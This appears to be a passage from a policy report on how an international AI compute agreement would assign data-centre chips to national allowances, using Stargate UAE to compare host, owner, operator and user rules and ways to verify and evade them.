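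Suppose Emirati investors hold 51 per cent of a company with 100,000 H100-equivalents and American investors hold 49 per cent. Under a majority-ownership rule, if the Emiratis sell two percentage points to the Americans, all 100,000 move to the United States' total. The Emiratis could still keep control through special voting shares, a veto over the budget or a right to repurchase the stake. The American affiliates rule, which has a 50 per cent threshold, could be gamed in the same way. Dividing the chips in proportion to ownership would remove most of the incentive, since the sale would then move only 2,000 H100-equivalents. With a threshold, inspectors would have to check votes, board appointments and options as well as shares.

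When a company merges or moves its headquarters, every chip in its group can shift to another state's allowance at once. The possible sale of G42 would have this effect, and it might be genuine. But inspectors could not easily tell a genuine sale from one designed to free up allowance, because both would involve the same documents. The agreement could delay the effect of any such change by, say, two years, but after a sale of G42 the UAE would then have to keep counting chips whose new American owner might ignore its wishes.

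### How far a register of chips would help

Chips, unlike shares or bank balances, have serial numbers, so each one could have an entry in an international register. No transfer would count until both the seller's state and the buyer's state had confirmed it. The 90-day register in the draft by Scher and colleagues would need an extra column for the owner.

This would stop a company from selling the same chip to two buyers in different states, backdating a sale to before the annual count, or losing 10,000 chips between two sets of accounts. Inspectors would also easily see if 100,000 chips changed hands without leaving the building, and could ask for the lease.

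The register would be much less useful for catching changes higher up the ownership chain. A sale of G42's shares, for example, would not change any entry. The register would also omit side agreements, such as a promise to sell the chips back for a dollar. The parties would need a second register that lists companies' shareholders, voting rights, leases and options, and it would have to include companies in states that keep ownership secret.

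Requiring both states to confirm a transfer would not prevent one that both wanted. Kenya might accept payment to have 100,000 H100-equivalents counted against its allowance, and the register would record the deal accurately. To stop such deals, the agreement would have to let inspectors reject transfers that left the same people in control of the chips. Inspectors would then be judging who controls the chips, and legal title would only be evidence of that.

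### Control, evidence and the cost of cheating

One advantage of the host rule is that the host government has physical control over the machines, even if it cannot see what they are computing. An owner's government has to act through the parent company, which works well when a company like Microsoft runs the machines it owns. But an owner that has leased its chips to someone else for five years may have no right to switch them off.

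Either rule could count each chip once. A host rule needs clear provisions for transit and data embassies, while an owner rule needs provisions for joint ventures, leases and companies without a parent, each of which is open to legal dispute.

The two rules differ more in how hard they are to evade. Under a host rule, moving an existing campus is slow and expensive, though the owners of new data centres can choose sites with allowances in mind. Under an owner rule, a company can sign contracts that change which state's allowance its chips count against, whether the chips are new or existing.

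Ownership records would become less reliable under the owner rule, because companies and governments would have a reason to arrange the paperwork differently once chips counted against the allowance of their declared owner's state. Researchers have traced far more chips to an owner than to a known facility, but companies published most of that information when nothing depended on it. By contrast, inspectors can check a chip's location by going to see it.

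## Counting by operator or by user, and rules that combine tests

Inspectors who visit a data centre can see the chips, but not who controls access to them or what they compute. Most of the evidence needed to apply an operator rule or a user rule is in cloud companies' records, and the companies would have a reason to alter those records if the records determined whose allowance the chips counted against.

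### Who can cut off a single customer

Several companies could probably shut down Stargate UAE, and an operator rule that treated all of them as operators would be useless. A better rule would cover only companies that can grant and withdraw one customer's access without interrupting the others. Oracle or OpenAI can presumably do this, but a landlord who can only cut the power can't.

The tools for this already exist. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains how cloud companies use management software to divide machines among customers, track what each one uses and bill them. Some customers rent "bare metal", so they install and run all the software themselves, but the cloud company still controls the network. If OpenAI rented bare metal from Oracle in Abu Dhabi, it would run nearly everything on the machines, but Oracle could still disconnect them, so Oracle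 would be the operator and OpenAI only the user.

To check this, an inspector could ask for the contracts and a list of administrator account holders. A live test would be better evidence. The supposed operator would suspend a dummy account, and the inspector would see whether any other company could restore it. The inspector wouldn't need to see any customer's data.

### Cloud companies as record-keepers

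Heim and colleagues wanted governments to use cloud companies much as they use banks, which keep records, check who their customers are and block some transactions. They rated record-keeping "highly feasible" because cloud companies already collect most of the information for billing and maintenance. They gave the same rating to cutting off a customer's account. Blocking a particular AI model is harder, because the company would have to look at the customer's code or data.

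The best argument for an operator rule is that a government can give orders to its own companies. If Oracle's machines in Abu Dhabi counted against the American allowance, the American government could order Oracle to produce its records or suspend a customer. It might not need the UAE's help unless Emirati law forbade Oracle to comply. Such conflicts arise. Heim and colleagues mention the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018 after the government had trouble getting data that American cloud companies stored abroad.

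The United States began to put part of the idea into practice. An executive order of October 2023 required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models. Early in 2024 the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for identifying foreign customers, which would also have covered foreign resellers of American cloud services. The government revoked the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still treats it as proof that reporting through cloud companies is feasible, which is generous because the order lasted only about 15 months and nobody had tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to cheat. The American rule of November 2026 on Chinese tenants revives some of the customer checks for a narrower purpose.

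International proposals rely less on cloud companies. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include some reporting of how much compute is in use, but few include customer checks.

A verifier from another country would also have less reason to trust the records. Heim and colleagues warn that a cloud company and an AI developer with close financial ties have unusually strong incentives to agree on false reports. At Stargate UAE, OpenAI is both an operator and the main customer. Baker and colleagues consider a harder case, in which a government organises the deception and the chip designer, the cloud company and the customer all take part. Billing records would then be very weak evidence unless inspectors could compare them with an independent measurement.

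### Changing the operator on paper

The simplest way to get around an operator rule would be to appoint a nominal operator. Suppose the United States had used up its allowance and Kenya had some to spare. Oracle could hand the administrator accounts at an American-run site to a Kenyan company, then do all the work itself under a "technical support" contract. This could be even cheaper than selling the chips and leasing them back, since nobody would have to finance a purchase.

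The live test would catch a careless version of this, because Oracle could still override the Kenyan company. If Oracle gave up its access and just told the Kenyans what to do, inspectors would have to rely on staff, since the engineers at the site would know whose instructions they followed. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring companies to send employees regularly to an office that the verifier has secured. Everyone would go, so an employer couldn't tell who had reported something. This would work less well at a site where AI agents did most of the administration and only a few people knew how it ran.

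Joint operation is harder to classify because it can be genuine. Suppose G42's compliance framework requires its consent before OpenAI admits a new customer. Both companies would then have to agree to admit a customer, so either could keep one out. Dividing the chips equally between the UAE and the United States would be simple, but it would encourage companies to add partners from states with spare allowance. An agreement could instead use the access logs to count the chips against the company that had actually admitted and removed customers over the past year. If G42 had approved every request without question, OpenAI would look like the real operator, but G42 might have had no reason to object to any request that year.

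Management contracts can also change hands just before a count. Suppose an American company ran a site of 200,000 H100-equivalents for 335 days of the year, and an Emirati company took over for the 30 days around the counting date. A count on that date would assign all 200,000 to the UAE. An average over the year would assign about 183,600 to the United States and 16,400 to the UAE:

200,000 × 335 ÷ 365 ≈ 183,600.

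Averaging does nothing about a permanent handover, and it shouldn't, provided that the new operator really takes control.

### Measuring use by customer

Under a user rule, a verifier needs to know who ultimately owns each customer, how many chips it rented, and for how long. The verifier doesn't necessarily need to know what the chips calculated. If the agreement counts chip-hours, a chip-hour spent on a weather forecast uses as much of the allowance as one spent on a chatbot.

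If the agreement counts FLOP, the hours a chip runs can be a very poor guide to the number of operations it performs. Baker and colleagues report that a chip may work at anything from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of its peak speed, depending on the task and the software. The verifier would also need to know the type of work if only training counted, or if training used up more of the allowance than answering queries.

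Chip-hours are fairly easy to measure. Baker and colleagues suggest putting an electricity meter on the supply to each server, with cameras or tamper-evident packaging to reveal interference. A working machine draws much more power than an idle one. The meters would show how many chips were busy but not which customer was using them, so inspectors would have to compare the readings with the operator's bills:

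busy chip-hours = hours billed to customers + the operator's own use + testing and repairs.

Suppose the first phase of Stargate UAE holds 200,000 H100-equivalents and a fifth of its capacity is idle over the year. The meters should record about 1.4 billion busy chip-hours. If the bills showed 1.1 billion for OpenAI and 175 million for Emirati ministries that rented chips, about 126 million chip-hours would be unbilled. That equals 14,400 chips running all year, which is too many to explain as routine testing.

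Heim and colleagues think it would be very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter the billing records of which machines it rented and for how long. Names, addresses and payment details are much easier to fake. So an honest operator can usually be sure how much computing an account used, but may be wrong about who was behind the account.

### What a verifier can check today

The evidence becomes less reliable as the questions become more detailed:

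| What the verifier wants to know | Main evidence | State of the methods |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips were busy, and for how long | Meters on servers, with cameras | Familiar equipment, but inspectors would have to install and protect it |
| Which account used them | Billing records | In use now, though each company has only its own |
| Who owns the account | Identity and ownership checks | Possible soon for large customers |
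| Whether the chips were training a model | Patterns in power use and network traffic | Accurate in tests, but unproven against disguise |
| Which model and data they used | Logs, special monitoring devices and re-running samples of the work | Needs further research and new equipment |

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states couldn't verify rules about the computations inside data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort. One of the schemes it describes would need new monitoring hardware in those data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides had checked and could use to analyse confidential information. The estimate already allows for some difficult conditions, since it assumes that training can be spread efficiently over many small sites and that states will want to protect military secrets.

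Counters built into the chips could take longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take four more years before enough of the new chips were in use. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but its counters are designed to help programmers find faults and would offer little protection against someone determined to falsify the counts.

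Distinguishing training from other work is closer to practical. Heim and colleagues describe software that identified AI workloads with 95 per cent accuracy, using records of more than 3,000 jobs. But researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than a commercial cloud would have. An error rate of 5 per cent would mean 500 mistakes in every 10,000 jobs, and each could lead to an accusation against a government.

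An operator could also disguise the work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a site that secretly replaces some of its query-answering with training. Training makes the power draw rise and fall in a regular rhythm, roughly once a second in one of the paper's illustrations. Filtering out the fluctuations near that rhythm would hide the training and leave the rest of the pattern unchanged. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead uses measurements of the current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip. Disguising the work should be harder with sensors this close to the chip than with one meter for a whole site, but a large campus would need a great many sensors.

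None of this reveals whose work it is, because a chip running a given program draws the same current whether the customer is French or Indian. Under a user rule based on chip-hours, inspectors would therefore do better to focus on identity checks and bills than on classifying workloads.

A limit on how much compute each state's companies own would avoid the problem. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier enforcing such a limit would only have to confirm that nobody had left a large cluster off the list, and could ignore what the chips were doing. The same is true of a limit on how much compute a state hosts.

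### What customers would have to reveal

Even a list of customers and their chip-hours would be commercially sensitive, because it would show OpenAI's rivals how much compute OpenAI had and when it was expanding. Checking the work itself would expose far more, because inspectors might need stored copies of training data and the queries people had sent.

Baker and colleagues note that such data can include medical records and classified intelligence. They suggest limiting the exposure by, for example, keeping the data for only a few days, letting large customers store their own, or storing it in the customer's country. An Emirati ministry's queries could then stay in the UAE. Storage would add roughly 0.01 per cent to the cost of running a large model. The main drawback is the risk of a leak or of misuse by a government.

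That risk exists even if the agreement asks for very little. *Compute Monitoring* warns that governments could make cloud companies inspect the data itself, not just usage records, to find out what customers were doing. Foreign customers have some reason to worry. According to Heim and colleagues, in 2022 the American government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. A Gulf government might therefore refuse to let an American operator keep detailed logs of its ministries' work, even if it supported the agreement.

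*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to postpone the disclosure. A device at the data centre's external connection would record a hash of all the traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes but reveals almost nothing about the data. If a dispute arose, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the recorded hashes. The method could reveal undeclared work at a known site, but it wouldn't find a hidden site.

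### Hiding the user

A customer could rent chips through an intermediary. Suppose an American developer wants 10,000 H100-equivalents in Abu Dhabi that won't count against the United States' allowance. A cloud company rents them to a reseller in Kenya, which rents them to a second reseller in Singapore, which rents them to the developer. The cloud company's bills would accurately name the Kenyan reseller. To find the real user, every reseller would have to report its customers, down to the company that decided what the chips computed.

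The developer could also set up a front company. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the thorough checks that banks make on risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on their ultimate owners. These checks are affordable for the few customers that rent thousands of chips, but not for every student who rents one chip for an afternoon, so the agreement would probably have to exempt small customers.

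The developer could then split its work among front companies. If customers with fewer than 100 H100-equivalents were exempt, it could rent its 10,000 through 125 companies with 80 each. A single cloud company might notice that the supposedly separate customers' machines were exchanging data, as they would in a large training run. This would be harder to notice if the developer used several cloud companies, which would need a way to share information about their customers. And if each front company ran its own copy of a finished model, different customers' machines would not need to exchange data.

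Splitting compute across companies is a bigger threat to an allowance than to a ban on large training runs. Heim and colleagues expected that a developer would need more than ten cloud companies to avoid a well-placed training limit, because each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. Under an allowance, a developer would gain from every chip it hid, even if it hid only a few hundred.

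An agreement could remove much of the incentive by counting any use without a confirmed user against the operator's home state. The 126 million missing chip-hours at Stargate UAE would then count against the United States. American cloud companies would have to answer to their own government for careless checks, and nobody would need to identify the students. The United States would object that small foreign customers all over the world were using up its allowance. It might accept the rule if the agreement gave it a larger allowance.

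### OpenAI or its Emirati customers?

Even when inspectors know who rented the chips, they may disagree about who used them. This could happen if 30,000 of the 200,000 H100-equivalents at Stargate UAE ran queries from Emirati government agencies all year.

If the agencies only have accounts with OpenAI, they are end customers and all 30,000 chips count against the United States. If a ministry rents the chips and runs its own software on them, the chips count against the UAE.

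The difficult case lies between these. A ministry might pay for 30,000 chips that run only OpenAI's model and answer only the ministry's queries, so that OpenAI controls the software and the ministry controls the workload. The most practical test is probably who can put the chips to a different use during the contract. If OpenAI can use them for other work at night, when the ministry sends few queries, they should count as OpenAI's. If they must stand idle until the ministry needs them, the ministry has something close to an exclusive lease, and they should count against the UAE's allowance.

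The two governments would have opposite interests in the wording. The United States would want "dedicated" services for Emirati agencies to count against the UAE's allowance, and the UAE would want them to look like ordinary accounts. OpenAI could fulfil either contract with much the same machines and staff.

Counting by the nationality of whoever sends the query would replace this dispute with a worse one. The rule would have to apply everywhere, so chips in Texas that answered a question from Abu Dhabi would also count against the UAE's allowance. OpenAI would have to sort all its traffic by nationality and decide how to count queries from an American tourist in Dubai.

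### Four ways to combine the tests

Since each test has weaknesses, negotiators might combine several. The next table applies four combinations to the first phase of Stargate UAE, using 200,000 H100-equivalents as a round figure. It assumes that G42 owns the chips, Oracle and OpenAI operate them, and over a year OpenAI uses 70 per cent of the chip-hours, Emirati ministries use 10 per cent and the rest go unused. The split in the last row is invented.

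| Combination | Counted against the UAE | Counted against the United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state with a link, in full | 200,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Host first, other tests as tie-breaks | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
| Stock to the host, use to the user | 200,000, and 175 million chip-hours | 1.23 billion chip-hours | 200,000, and 1.40 billion chip-hours |
| Joint declaration by both states | 60,000 | 140,000 | 200,000 |

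**Every state with a link.** Counting a data centre against every state with a link to it is the hardest combination to game. To keep Stargate UAE off the American allowance, the companies would have to remove every American operator and user, and adding a nominal owner in Kenya would only make the campus count against a third state. The drawback is double counting. A campus in Texas with only American companies would use up 200,000 of the world's allowances, while an identical one in Abu Dhabi would use up 400,000. In effect the agreement would penalise foreign investment, and the Gulf states would have little reason to join.

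Dividing the chips equally among the linked states would correct the total, with 100,000 each for the UAE and the United States. It would also bring back the incentive to cheat. If G42 sold the chips to a Kenyan leasing company and rented them back, Kenya would become a third linked state and each share would fall to about 66,700.

**A rule can use one main test with tie-breaks**, and the order of the tests then matters a great deal. If location comes first, Stargate UAE's chips count against the UAE, and the other tests are needed only in unusual cases. For example, if the UAE had not joined the agreement, the chips could count against the operator's home state, so American companies couldn't escape the limits by building in a non-party state. This version is easy to verify but, like a plain host rule, would leave American companies free to expand in the Gulf.

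If the operator test came first, the chips would normally count against the United States. But if G42 turned out to have a veto over new customers, the test would produce a tie, and a location tie-break would move all 200,000 chips to the UAE. A test that often produces ties is a poor one to put first, because a clause in a private contract could then matter more than everything inspectors could see at the site.

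The agreement could count installed compute against the host state and compute use against the user's state. The two accounts would use different units, so the same chips could appear in both without double counting. The host's account would limit how much compute stood in the UAE, including idle chips. The user's account would limit how much compute American companies used, in the Gulf or anywhere else. This resembles the double ceilings on tanks that European states negotiated in 1999 but never brought into force.

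It would also be the most expensive combination to verify. The American account would have to include what American companies used in Texas, so inspectors would need bills from data centres everywhere, not only those with foreign tenants. They could start with the few developers that use the most compute.

The two limits could also conflict. If the United States had only 1 billion chip-hours left for the year, OpenAI would have to give up about 226 million of the chip-hours it wanted at Stargate UAE. That is a year's output from nearly 26,000 chips, which would still count against the UAE's limit. The UAE would then want other tenants and might be less selective about them.

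Most data centres would count against the host state's allowance, but a separate register would cover large cross-border sites. If a large site's host, owner, operator and main users came from different states, those states would sign one declaration. It would name the company in each role, divide the chips between the states' allowances, and specify which government had to admit inspectors, keep the bills and order a shutdown. The shares would have to add up to the number of chips at the site.

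The declaration would also make it easier to assign blame. Baker and colleagues argue that a cloud company or host government can be expected to notice a violation before an international verifier does, so its silence may suggest involvement. That inference is fair only if everyone knows beforehand who was supposed to report. If the UAE and the United States had both signed the declaration for Stargate UAE, neither could claim that the site was the other's responsibility.

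The number of large sites looks manageable. The survey by Richardson and colleagues implies about 140 American-operated projects outside the United States, and many of those would be too small to need a declaration. Microsoft's cloud in the UAE would be harder to declare than Stargate UAE because its customers change constantly. Its declaration could list only the largest customers and assign a fixed share to everyone else.

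It is harder to decide what should happen when the states can't agree. If a disputed site counted against the host until they agreed, the United States could leave the full count with the host by refusing to sign. If the site counted in full against both, each would have a reason to compromise, but the one with more unused allowance could wait longer and demand concessions. A change of tenant would reopen the bargaining unless the declaration contained a formula for adjusting the shares.

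Other parties would also care about the split. The UAE and the United States could agree to count all 200,000 against whichever country's allowance had more room, which would amount to trading allowances. The world total would still be correct, but China might have joined mainly to limit how much compute American companies could use. It would probably insist that a minimum share count against the user's home state, and inspectors would then need to know who the users were at every registered site.
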